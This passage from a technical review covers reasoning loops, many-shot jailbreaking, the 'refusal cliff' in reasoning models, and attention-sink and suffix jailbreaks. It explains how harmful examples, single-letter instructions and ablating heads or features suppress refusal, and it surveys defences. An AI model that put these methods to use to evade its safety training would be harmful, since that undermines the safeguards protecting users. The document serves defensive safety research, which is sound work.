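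The test sets also had about as many looping chains as normal ones, but loops are much rarer in ordinary use. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the alarm caught 76% of looping chains, with a false alarm rate of 28%. If 5% of 1,000 chains looped, it would give 38 correct warnings and 266 false ones at those rates, so seven out of eight warnings would interrupt a normal chain.

### Warning before it starts

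*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, November 2026), the most careful test of early warning, separates three jobs a monitor can do: classify a finished answer, detect a loop under way, and warn of one before it begins. Researchers usually score monitors by AUROC, the probability that a random looping answer gets a higher score than a random normal one. This measure ignores when the high score occurs. A rule that flags only the last token of any answer that reaches the length limit had an AUROC of at least 0.998, although by then the loop had already used up the limit.

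De Negri's group collected ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three chat models and marked the start of each loop at the first token of the first copy. Human reviewers checked these labels in the test sets. The group trained linear probes on the residual stream to become active from 256 tokens before the loop started, and set each alarm threshold so that at most 5% of normal validation answers would trigger it. As a baseline, they used random alarms with the same false alarm rate. Among looping answers that triggered an alarm, the table shows how often the first alarm came before the loop.

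| Model | Probe warns before the loop | Random alarms | Median first alarm of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The probes detected at least 99% of loops in all three models, but they warned in advance only in Apertus and Llama. Retraining the layers below the probe improved advance warning somewhat, to 72% in Apertus and 39% in Mistral, but it requires a second pass through those layers. None of the simple rules based on repeated words or the model's confidence warned much more often than random alarms.

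Even the successful probes may partly be measuring length. In Apertus and Llama, loops typically began after a normal answer would have ended, so position in the text alone helps predict them. The warnings also transferred poorly to programming and medical prompts, which the probes had not seen in training. On those prompts, the share of loops with an advance warning fell to 20% in Llama and 12% in Mistral.

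De Negri and colleagues report much shorter lead times than Duan and colleagues, but the two are not comparable because they were measured differently. Duan's group measured from the start of exact repetition in very long chains of thought, while De Negri's measured from the first copy of the passage, before anything has repeated, in answers of at most 4,096 tokens. Lead times also depend on how many false alarms a monitor accepts, since one that accepts many will tend to sound earlier.

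None of their three models is a reasoning model, and no reasoning model seems to have been tested as strictly. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tried to predict after only 150 tokens whether a chain of thought would fail to finish. De Negri and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.61 for one of its models, where 0.5 is chance.

Zhang and Wang's group had more success with a classifier that follows attention over time. They tested it on three sets of deliberately provoked loops. Repetition began after an average of 994 tokens in the first set, 2,141 in the second and 4,447 in the third. The classifier's confidence that something was wrong passed 50% after 75 tokens in the first set, 997 in the second and 450 in the third. With a 90% threshold, the warning came too late in two of the three sets. The alarm after 75 tokens may be a response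 to an unusual request rather than to a developing loop, and the group did not set a false alarm rate for these thresholds.

### What a warning is worth

An early warning saves little more computation than stopping the model soon after it starts repeating itself. Suppose a model is about to repeat a 100-token passage until it reaches a limit of 30,000 tokens. Software that waits for three exact copies stops the model after 300 repeated tokens. A probe that warns 172 tokens before the first copy saves another 472 tokens, less than 2% of the limit.

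The better argument for an early warning is that it lets the model continue from text that does not yet contain a loop. Pipis's stronger teacher model escaped the loop when it continued from an early point in a student's chain of thought, but not from a later point, after several rounds of repetition. Duan's group tested this more directly by inserting an instruction to conclude, either when their alarm went off or after a passage had repeated three times. With the 7-billion-parameter student, the early instruction ended the chain of thought within 4,000 tokens in 88% of cases, and the later one did so in 80%. They tested only 50 loops, so the difference is four chains, and they counted a chain as a success if the model stopped thinking, whether or not its answer was right.

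## When many examples in the prompt outweigh refusal training

A prompt can supply a pattern for a model to continue, just as the model's own output does in a loop. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) showed that a long prompt containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can make a chat model comply with a new one that it would normally refuse. A handful of examples usually had no effect, but beyond a certain number, each added example made compliance more likely, up to the 256 tested. The problem arose as context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens in early 2023 to as many as a million a year later.

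### What the power law says

To track the effect, researchers record the probability that a model gives to a particular compliant reply and take its negative logarithm, which falls as the reply becomes more likely. With n examples in the prompt, it roughly follows a power law:

−log P(compliant reply) = C × n^(−α)

C measures how unlikely the reply is at the start, and α measures how quickly examples make it more likely. (Some versions add a constant.) On a plot with two logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line whose height depends on C and whose slope depends on α. This table uses invented values, C = 8 and α = 0.5.

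| Examples | −log P | Probability of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

If a defence doubles C, the number of examples needed for a 37% probability of a harmful reply rises from 64 to 256. If it halves α instead, the number rises to 4,096, and if it brings α to zero, extra examples have no effect. When Anthropic fine-tuned a model to refuse prompts with many examples, it still gave harmful replies, but only after more examples.

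Performance on harmless tasks followed the same kind of law, and larger models often needed fewer examples. Anthropic took both findings as signs that the effect is ordinary in-context learning applied to a harmful pattern.

The researchers also worked out how such a law could arise. In their simplified model, one attention head reads a vector from each example and averages them. As the number of examples n grows, the average converges, and the gap between the chance of compliance and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The head's attention to the first token, the attention sink, adds another term of the same form, because that token's share of attention falls as examples are added.

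An induction head fits this model, but a function-vector head that summarises the examples fits it equally well. The power law therefore doesn't favour either kind of head as the cause, and the researchers did not test the mechanism.

The shape of the curve is weak evidence. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted four formulas to seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Their average errors ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

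### Is the model copying?

Researchers suspected induction heads because Olsson and colleagues had proposed that they account for most in-context learning. Literal copying cannot be the whole explanation, since the prompt does not contain the answer to a new request. At most, the heads could make a reply begin as the earlier replies did, without a refusal, and the rest would come from what the model learned in training. If so, switching the heads off should restore refusal, and the loss of refusals should depend more on the form of the examples than on their subject.

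Nobody seems to have published the ablation for prompts of this kind. In the nearest test, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023, *Overthinking the Truth*) gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task, all with wrong labels, and the models increasingly copied the errors. In predictions read from intermediate layers, correct and incorrect labels had similar effects until a certain depth, after which the incorrect ones lowered accuracy.

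In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged 65.5% when the examples in the prompt had correct labels and 37.4% when they had wrong ones. Switching off all the attention heads in the later layers raised accuracy with wrong labels to 47.6% and barely changed accuracy with correct ones. Switching off the feed-forward blocks in those layers did almost nothing. In the larger GPT-NeoX, removing the late heads did not help. Halawi and colleagues then identified five heads that attend to the wrong labels of similar examples. Removing them cut the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels by 38.9% on average over 14 datasets.

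This is good causal evidence that a few heads can spread a bad pattern, but more than half of the gap remained, and the labels were already in the prompt, available to copy. The heads may not be ordinary induction heads, because they were concentrated in late layers, whereas Yin and Steinhardt found most induction heads in the early and middle layers.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested refusal itself, but with harmful requests wrapped in other text rather than long series of examples. Switching off selected attention heads reduced harmful compliance and mostly spared benign behaviour, while turning the same heads down partway had weak and inconsistent effects. The share of attention on the wrapping was no different when the model complied than when it refused, so an attention map would not have revealed the problem.

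A repair of this sort could also impair useful abilities. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) warns against removing the heads that Halawi's group found, or similar ones that carry over a rule instead of a word, because they also help models solve a cipher and add in base 8.

The prediction about form has had a more direct test. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed two kinds of example, in which an assistant helps with either a harmless request or a harmful one. Both have the same form, a request followed by a helpful reply. If form were all that mattered, they would be interchangeable, and in none of the four models were they. To measure the influence of each kind, Dai and Patel fitted this formula to the replies:

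log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(harmful examples + 1) + β₂ log(harmless examples + 1)

In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, β₂ was about −0.2, so adding 31 harmless examples would roughly halve the odds of compliance. OLMo-3.1-32B showed no such effect, which counts against the explanation that the extra text merely drew attention away from the harmful examples. The fourth model, gpt-oss-20b, hardly complied regardless of the number of examples. It also has learned sink values, but its safety training differs from that of the others, so its resistance is only weak evidence about attention sinks.

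In another experiment, every reply in the examples began with the same phrase. When the phrase was neutral, Llama repeated it in 86.9% of its refusals, so a model can copy the phrase and still refuse. When the phrase signalled willingness, Gemma used it in 0.1% of its refusals and 52.1% of its compliant replies, so it often complied without copying the phrase.

These results are strong evidence against literal copying, but they don't rule out heads that match more abstractly, like the one Olsson's group found that attended to earlier lines with the same categories. Such a head could attend to earlier harmful requests and pass on information about how the assistant had treated them.

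### Three rival explanations

Function-vector heads seem more likely than induction heads to explain why many examples can outweigh refusal training, because they matter more in tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. This evidence is indirect, though, since it comes from harmless tasks. A proper test would switch off each kind of head while leaving the other on, as Yin and Steinhardt did, but count refusals.

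Another explanation starts from what the examples tell the model about the speaker. A language model trained on text by many authors has to work out who is writing, and a long record of harmful compliance is evidence that the assistant in this conversation doesn't refuse. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put this into a formula:

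log-odds of the new character = b + γ N^(1 − d) + a m

Here b is the model's initial leaning, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of each, and d makes later examples count for less. The last term represents the effect of steering, which adds a vector of strength m to the residual stream. With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and d = 0.5, the log-odds reach zero, an even chance, at 16 examples. If steering subtracts 2 from the log-odds, it takes 36 examples to reach zero.

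Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about personality, such as whether the model would do anything to get what it wants. Its predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, and its predicted tipping points were nearly as accurate. But the formula has four fitted numbers and describes averages, and answering "yes" to a personality question is much simpler than complying with a harmful request.

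Arora and colleagues included harmful requests when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after chat training. In their fits, the training lowered the initial probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought it back. This would explain why Anthropic's fine-tuning only raised the number of examples needed to elicit it. The speaker account describes what a model infers but not which heads do the inferring, so it could be true alongside either account based on heads.

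Dai and Patel's comparison of training stages also fits this explanation. After supervised fine-tuning alone, OLMo became more compliant with harmful requests as the prompt included more harmless examples, as if any helpful reply were evidence that the speaker never refuses. This effect disappeared after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

The most recent explanation compares the examples to fine-tuning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded the residual stream at the end of a harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They plotted it on two axes fitted to separate harmful from harmless prompts. With one example before it, the request lay in the harmful region, where models refuse. With 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples it moved steadily towards the harmless region,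 and at 16 it was entirely inside. (This Chen is not the one behind the gradient experiments on attention sinks.)

They argue that the examples shift the request's vector much as training on them would:

shift ≈ (η / N) × (sum, over the N examples, of the change that a training step of size 1 on each would cause)

η is the size of the implied training step. The paper presents this as a proof, but the derivation starts by assuming that the context acts like a training step and works out what follows. The formula also divides by N, so it gives the *average* effect of the examples. Unless η grows with N, it does not predict the steady drift it is meant to explain.

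The drift itself is a useful observation, but it is correlational. Any process that made a model treat the request as acceptable would probably move the vector in this direction. Nor does crossing into the harmless region guarantee compliance, since Chen and colleagues report that prompts with 32 examples succeeded only 63.5% of the time against Llama and 39.5% against Qwen. (Elsewhere the paper gives a lower figure for Qwen at 32 examples, 22.0%.)

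### Fine-tuning that flattens the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, combined two defences in Llama-3.1-8B, input cleaning and fine-tuning. Input cleaning removes from the user's text the special markers that tell a chat model who is speaking, so that invented assistant replies no longer look like the model's own. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 texts. Some were many-example prompts that ended in an appropriate reply, and others were ordinary conversations and number sequences for the model to continue.

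The table shows how often another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified the replies as appropriate. Each prompt contained the largest number of examples tested, which was 28 for the third set of questions and 48 for the rest.

| Examples in the prompt | No defence | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
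| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults to the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Fine-tuning also changed the slope of the power law, which Anthropic's fine-tuning had not done. In three of the four sets, extra examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely. In the first set a shallow slope remained, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Such a prompt would fit easily in Llama 3.1's context window of 128,000 tokens, although they describe it as four times the size of the window.

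Ackerman and Panickssery credit the flatter slope to including cleaned inputs in the training, but the number of examples in the training prompts may matter as much. Anthropic's researchers trained on prompts with up to ten examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained with up to 65 and tested with no more than 48, so their model never faced a longer series than it had seen in training. The steeper slope might return with more than 65 examples.

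Fine-tuning did little harm to ordinary in-context learning. On a task where the model had to infer from examples alone how to convert ones and zeros into the words "odd" and "even", the fine-tuned model did as well as the original. This task resembles the number sequences in the training mix, so it is a fairly easy test. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests. Its style was somewhat worse in long, harmless conversations, where Claude picked the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%.

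If fine-tuning can stop a model from following harmful examples without impairing its ability to learn from other examples, the two behaviours are separable in practice. They may still use the same attention heads, since the model could have learned to recognise a suspicious series of examples and refuse, while the circuit that follows examples stayed the same. Measuring induction and function-vector scores before and after fine-tuning would help to show whether that circuit changed.

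Input cleaning worked, which fits the speaker account, because examples that don't look like the assistant's own words are weaker evidence about it. But Ackerman and Panickssery suspect it worked partly because this small model couldn't make sense of the unfamiliar markers. They also tried steering the model with vectors meant to represent who was speaking. Weak steering had no effect, and strong steering also disrupted normal learning from examples. If the speaker account is right, steering should have worked better, although the vectors may not have represented the speaker as intended.

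### One refusal at the end

Chen and colleagues' defence leaves the model unchanged and adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's request. Against prompts with 32 harmful examples, the attack success rate fell from 63.5% to 4.2% in Llama, from 39.5% to 3.5% in Qwen and from 10.2% to 4.5% in GPT-4o. It stayed at about 4% or less in tests with up to 256 examples.

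The refusal's position in the prompt made a large difference. In Llama, the attack's success rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start and 42.5% with the same refusal in the middle. Anthropic's researchers had seen something similar when they put a set of refusals before a long prompt, which reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%. A different change to the prompt reduced it to 2%.

Chen and colleagues explain their result as a training step in the opposite direction, which pulls the request's vector back into the region where the model refuses. This cannot happen in Llama or Qwen, because the causal mask prevents the request from receiving information from later text. The added refusal can affect only later tokens, including the one from which the model begins its reply.

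A simpler explanation is that models give recent examples extra weight, and the most recent reply in the prompt is now a refusal. In Dai and Patel's experiments, compliance in the three susceptible models was 13 to 35 percentage points lower when harmless examples separated the harmful ones from the final request. Real fine-tuning also favours recent examples, so the effect of position doesn't rule out the comparison with fine-tuning. But the defence's success is at least as good evidence that models continue a pattern, which is closer to the induction account than to the theory that inspired the defence.

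The pattern would have to be abstract, because the model did not start refusing everything. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%, while a competing defence based on fine-tuning raised it to 28.0%. Scores in mathematics, general knowledge and the use of long documents fell by half a point or less. None of these tests measures how well the model learns a new task from many examples, so any harm to in-context learning is unknown. A refusal inserted after a hundred translation examples might well interrupt the pattern the user wanted.

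The defence also reduced the success rate of two kinds of gradual, multi-turn attack to zero in all four models in the main comparison. Those attacks don't depend on long series of examples, so the added refusal seems to act as a general reminder rather than counter one specific mechanism.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that safety instructions at the start of the context became less effective as the context grew, until the model did worse than with no instructions at all. Steering towards refusal at every token remained effective. But Bigelow's formula suggests that a long enough series of examples should still overcome steering of a fixed strength, because such steering moves the tipping point without removing it. The *Constitutional adapters* experiment lengthened the context but did not test refusal steering against hundreds of harmful examples.

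## When the model detects harm and answers anyway

Chen and colleagues found that the model's representation of a harmful request moved closer to those of harmless requests as more examples came before it. The model may have stopped detecting the harm, or it may have detected the harm but still not refused. If the model still detects the harm, defenders can use that signal to trigger an alarm or train the model to reconnect it to the output. Otherwise, they have to restore the signal first.

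### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for the failure in reasoning models. They trained a linear probe on last-layer vectors from 256 examples, some of them refusals of harmful requests and the rest ordinary replies to harmless ones. For a vector h, the probe computes

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned and the sigmoid σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. The probe was more than 95% accurate on new examples. The team then applied it to every token from the start of a harmful prompt to the end of the model's chain of thought.

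In models with poor safety results, the score rose gradually, levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens. These fixed tokens close the chain of thought, just before the answer begins. The team call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that usually refused showed little or no cliff. When the team cut the reasoning short and made a model answer at once, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often.

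The closing tokens are the same in every chain, so whatever lowers the score there must come from earlier text, and only attention heads can bring it. To find the heads responsible, the team took each head's output at the cliff, set the outputs of the other heads in its layer to zero, and gave the result to the probe without the sigmoid:

head's score = w · (what this head adds to the residual stream) + b

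A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. The formula captures only a head's direct effect and leaves out any effect its output has through later layers. A head with a negative score is therefore only a candidate until ablation confirms its effect.

Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 originally gave harmful replies to 31 or 32% of the requests in one standard test. Switching off the worst 3% of heads brought that below 10%. Switching off 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but removing that many can make the generated text incoherent, so the team measured actual replies only with 1% and 3% removed.

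This is causal evidence that the heads matter, but it has gaps. The main results compare the ablated models with intact ones, not with models that had lost random heads, and a damaged model may give fewer harmful replies because it gives fewer useful replies of any kind. The team also warn that the same heads may serve other tasks and that other heads may compensate for their loss. They infer that the heads pick up particular content from the reasoning, which an attention knockout could test. Nothing in the experiment suggests that attention sinks are involved, but the knockout would also show whether they are.

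### Recognising harm is not the same as intending to refuse

In the probe's training set, every refusal followed a harmful request and every ordinary reply followed a harmless one. The probe could therefore have scored well just by detecting harm. If it did, the high scores during the reasoning show that the model recognised a harmful request, not that it was about to refuse.

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied harm detection and refusal separately in Qwen3-4B, a model whose reasoning can be turned on or off. One probe compared harmful requests with harmless ones, and another compared harmful requests the model refused with harmful requests it answered. Harmful and harmless requests were clearly separable with reasoning on or off. Refused and answered requests were separable in later layers with reasoning off, but they overlapped during a chain of thought.

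So this model retained the information that a request was harmful while it reasoned, without a clear sign of whether it would refuse. The high plateau that Yin and colleagues found is therefore more likely to reflect harm detection than an intention to refuse, although they studied other models. (Yan's group averaged the scores over the whole chain, which could hide a refusal signal that appears at only a few tokens.)

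Thinking also made harmful replies more common in all four Qwen3 models that Yan and colleagues tested. The largest difference was in the 32-billion-parameter model, where 23.1% of replies were harmful with thinking on and 7.6% with it off.

With thinking off, the prompt still contains an empty space where the chain of thought would go, and some heads attended strongly to it when the model refused. Removing these heads lowered the refusal signal more than removing random heads did, so they contributed to that signal, even though their attention looks like a sink on an attention map because the space has no content of its own. The tokens there may have collected information about the request from the text before them.

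### The first sentence can settle it

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the failure at the opposite end of the chain of thought, at its start. They extracted refusal vectors from ordinary chat models and used them to measure the refusal signal in reasoning models built on the same base models. While the reasoning models processed a harmful prompt, their refusal signal stayed partly in line with that of the chat models, but it dropped sharply at the first token they generated.

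The size of this drop varied widely. The gap between the two models' readings widened by 189% of their average strength in the Llama-based 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, but by only 20% in the Qwen-based 7-billion-parameter student.

Yang's group tested whether the start of the reasoning matters by making the models begin it with a single safety-related word. Harmful replies fell from 37% to 4% in the Llama-based student and from 49% to 20% in the Qwen-based one. When the group instead added the refusal direction at the first token, the rates fell to 7% and 15%.

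Both groups studied these two students, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Part of it may come from the measurements. Yin's group rescaled every prompt and chain to a common length before averaging, which could hide a dip at a single token. If their probe mostly detects harm, its score also might not fall where the refusal signal does. The interventions don't settle where refusal fails either, because changing the first word changes all the text that follows.

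In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested the effect of that text directly. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, then generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance) and compared how much the scores varied.

Suppose one chain always leads to a score of 0 and another always to 1. The standard deviation is 0 within each chain but 0.5 when the answers are pooled. A large difference between the two means the outcome depends on which chain the model happened to write. In all four models, fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation. In gpt-oss-20b the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, so its answer was almost certain once the reasoning was complete.

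The researchers then took 32 requests per model whose outcome depended especially on the chain, and regenerated the rest of the text after each sentence. In the Llama-based student, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and openings with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. These openings had broadly similar effects in the Qwen-based student, which learned from the same teacher. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was determined more gradually.

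This favours ordinary conditioning, in which a model continues from what it has already written. Dilution is a poor explanation here because one sentence adds very little text to compete for attention. The heads at the cliff could still be real, but they may pass on an outcome that the reasoning has already determined. But the 32 requests were chosen because the chain mattered for them, so they don't show how often in general a first sentence decides the outcome.

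Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from all four models. Harmful compliance rose, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30%. A single direction evidently describes refusal less completely in models that reason first.

### An instruction to answer with one letter

A model can also stop refusing without any adversarial text. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Such tests usually tell the model to reply with only the letter of the right option. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares this format with open-ended versions of the same questions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

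With the letter instruction, the models almost never refused, even on questions that they usually refused when asked openly. They were also right about as often on those questions as on the rest. A good or bad score on the test therefore says little about whether a model would refuse. (A single letter is also a much less harmful reply than a written explanation, so answering is not always a mistake.)

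The researchers measured refusal by the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. On questions that Llama usually refused, this probability fell from about 0.5 to 0.05 when they added the letter instruction. Merely introducing the question as multiple choice had much less effect.

The results for the refusal direction were similar. About a third of the way through Llama's layers, the questions it usually refused had a cosine similarity to this direction of 0.11 to 0.12 when asked openly, but less than 0.04 with the letter instruction. For harmless prompts, the similarity was about 0.03.

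Ablating ten of the heads that contribute most to the letters' logits lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised the refusal measure from about 0.008 to 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. In Qwen3-8B, ablation hardly affected the letters, and the refusal measure stayed near zero.

The researchers conclude that choosing a letter competes with refusing. That is true at the output, where softmax probabilities must sum to one, but the ablation doesn't show that these heads suppress refusal inside the network. If the letters and a refusal were the only options, lowering every letter's logit by 1.9 would raise the refusal's probability from 0.008 to 0.05 without changing its own logit. The control with random heads doesn't rule out this explanation, since random heads don't raise the letters' logits.

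The order of the layers is also a problem for the stronger claim. The ablated heads are in the last quarter of the network, but the reading along the refusal direction was already low a third of the way through. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones at the same token, so something else must have kept that reading low. The best explanation is that the model conditions on the instruction as usual and treats the task as an exam question, and task-specific heads then produce the answer letter. The experiment did not measure harm detection separately, so it does not show whether Llama detected harm in these questions.

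### What survives an attack

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) studied requests that a model refused in plain form but answered in an adversarial version. (This is a different Yin from the one who wrote about the refusal cliff.) About 10,000 attempts produced only 176 such pairs for Llama 3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B. For each pair, the researchers measured how much each attention head up to the middle layers contributed to the refusal direction.

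Some heads, mostly in early layers, were active on the plain request and suppressed in the adversarial version. Others, in the middle layers, were even more active on the adversarial version. To test the early group, the researchers suppressed its contributions on plain harmful requests. Harmful replies rose from about zero to 99.5% in Llama 3 and 83.7% in Llama 2, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% when they did the same to random heads.

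This partly repeats the finding of Arditi and colleagues, because it removes the early heads' contributions to the refusal direction. It also shows that suppressing a few heads is enough to disable refusal. The researchers claim only that this is one way to do so, and they note that real attacks may work in other ways.

The evidence that harm features survive is more mixed. Under attack, the average activity of middle-layer heads along the refusal direction was 72% of its level on plain harmful requests in Llama 3, and 56% in Llama 2. But this average uses absolute values, so a head pushing against refusal counts as much as one pushing towards it. Removing the robust middle heads lowered the average by only 14% and 18% respectively, so most of the remaining activity came from elsewhere.

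A detector built from many internal components gives stronger evidence that the networks contained information about harm that their replies did not reflect. Its score is macro-F1, which accounts for both missed harm and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. Over ten test sets, the detector scored 0.888 in Llama 3 8B, while treating the model's own refusals as a detector gave 0.797. The difference was much larger in a small Gemma model, 0.853 compared with 0.470.

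This still doesn't separate harm from refusal, because the usual refusal direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Chua and colleagues took a harm direction from the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction from the fixed tokens that follow it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were similar in the middle layers but much less similar in later ones, where a prompt can activate one without the other.

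They then examined successful attacks from three families and found a different pattern in each. One family left the harm signal active but suppressed refusal, so the model detected the harm and answered anyway. Another suppressed the harm signal while the refusal direction remained active, and the model still complied. The third suppressed both, and its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

Refusal can therefore fail in either of the ways that Chen's results left open, depending on the input. In the family with an active refusal direction, the model still answers, so a high reading on that direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

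Once the model began writing its harmful reply, the harm signal returned, strongly for the first two families and more weakly for the one that had suppressed both signals. The measured strengths are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the team measured each family's signal at the token where it peaked. Still, a monitor that keeps reading the model's internal state during the reply could catch some attacks that a check of the prompt would miss.

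*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) qualifies the claim that harm features survive. It studies features, which are internal patterns that become active only when their input passes a threshold. A feature may be inactive because nothing in the text drives it, or because other active features suppress it. For example, if the threshold were 2, a feature that received 5 units of drive and 4 of suppression would be inactive, just like one that received no input. Examining only the active features can't distinguish these two cases.

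To find features that are held down and also matter for refusal, they multiply three numbers:

score = drive × suppression × share of refusals that fail without the feature

In five models, switching off a single feature turned up to 82.5% of the tested refusals into compliance. The researchers also compared refused requests with adversarial versions that succeeded. In the adversarial versions, the highest-scoring features were suppressed two to four times as strongly, and their activity was up to 80% lower. Strengthening the features that suppress them, without changing the prompt, also increased compliance on related requests, but strengthening random features did not.

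These findings are compatible with a surviving harm signal. Swain and Dutta chose features by whether refusal depended on them, so many may belong to the path that turns detection into refusal. But some could be detectors for a particular kind of harm. In that case, only some harm features survive, so a monitor should read many of them.

### Can a sink push against refusal?

None of these experiments tested attention sinks directly. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, an ICML 2026 workshop abstract, reports that one class of adversarial text creates sinks that push against the refusal direction, and that weakening those sinks cut attack success by up to 84%. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced the effect of such text to the attention it receives from the last tokens before the answer. Suppressing that attention at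 least halved attack success, with little downside.

This is the most direct evidence that sinks can lower refusal. The abstract gives only the largest reduction, so the typical effect may be much smaller. An idle sink can only shrink a head's output, so a sink that pushes against refusal must have a substantial value vector, as a broadcast sink does.

The sink explanation is hard to distinguish from ordinary conditioning, because a token that draws a lot of attention and has a large value vector influences the output as any important word does. Yin, Han and Li found something similar when they divided each head's activity among the tokens it attended to. The words of the harmful request affected the suppressed and robust heads similarly, but the added adversarial text lowered the activity of the suppressed heads and raised that of the robust ones.

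Weakening a sink also moves attention to other tokens, so refusal could return because the model attends more to the harmful request, even if the sink had not been suppressing refusal. A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping the attention weights fixed and removing only the part of the sink's value vector that acts on the refusal direction. If refusal returned, the sink's own contribution would have been suppressing it.

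Strong attention to the added text is probably part of the mechanism for this class of adversarial text, and sinks are a plausible description of how that attention arises. Neither study tested prompts with many examples or long runs of one word, so the result doesn't extend to them.

### Repairing the path to refusal

Although ablating 3% of heads worked in the refusal-cliff experiments, Yin and colleagues recommend training instead, because ablation may harm other abilities and needs special software. They use the cliff to choose the training examples. For each one, they compute

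misalignment = highest refusal score during the reasoning − refusal score at the end

Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drop, out of about 40,000, reduced harmful replies on one standard test from 32.0% to 5.0% in the Llama-based model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the Qwen-based one. Training on the full set reduced them further, to 2.5% and 1.0%, but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 2.0 and 2.5 points, compared with 1.0 and 0.7 for the small set. The main comparison does not include training on 700 randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the selection.

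Yang and colleagues make a smaller change. They keep the model's weights fixed and train a single extra token, which they insert where the reasoning begins. On plain harmful requests, the token reduced harmful replies from 37.3% to 2.2% in the Llama-based student and from 49.2% to 4.8% in the Qwen-based one. Its position matters, since a token trained for the front of the prompt did not help.

Adversarial requests still succeeded 16 to 25% of the time with the extra token. The group's explanation is that such text often acts earlier, by changing whether the model detects harm. The Qwen-based student also had an error rate of 37.2% instead of 13.2% on a test for excessive refusals.

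The repair that Coalson and Hong propose, training a model to refuse while its known refusal directions are switched off, is more ambitious. It takes ten rounds, each of which adds a new direction to those removed. If Q is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions found so far, each residual-stream vector h becomes

h − QQᵀh

This removes h's components along those directions. On harmless prompts, which go through the network unchanged, the training keeps the network's replies close to the original model's.

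In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised harmful compliance only from 0% to 1%. In a version whose training had removed just one direction at a time, harmful compliance rose to 97%. That version also had several directions that could produce a refusal, but they were not independent.

However, the trained model may not use ten separate directions. The first five were active on harmful prompts, and attacks weakened them by 10 to 58% without suppressing all five at once. The last five were almost inactive. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds trained the model to refuse in a way that no linear direction captures. If so, monitoring only refusal directions would miss part of how this model refuses.

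They also tested the defence fairly severely, tuning three of the six kinds of attack directly against each defended model. The attacks' average success rate was 1.6%, not significantly lower than the 2.1% against the closest competitor, a defence that trains models to withstand disturbances to their internal values. Their models had a clearer advantage on harmless prompts, answering 88.5% on average, compared with 77.6% for the competitor's models.

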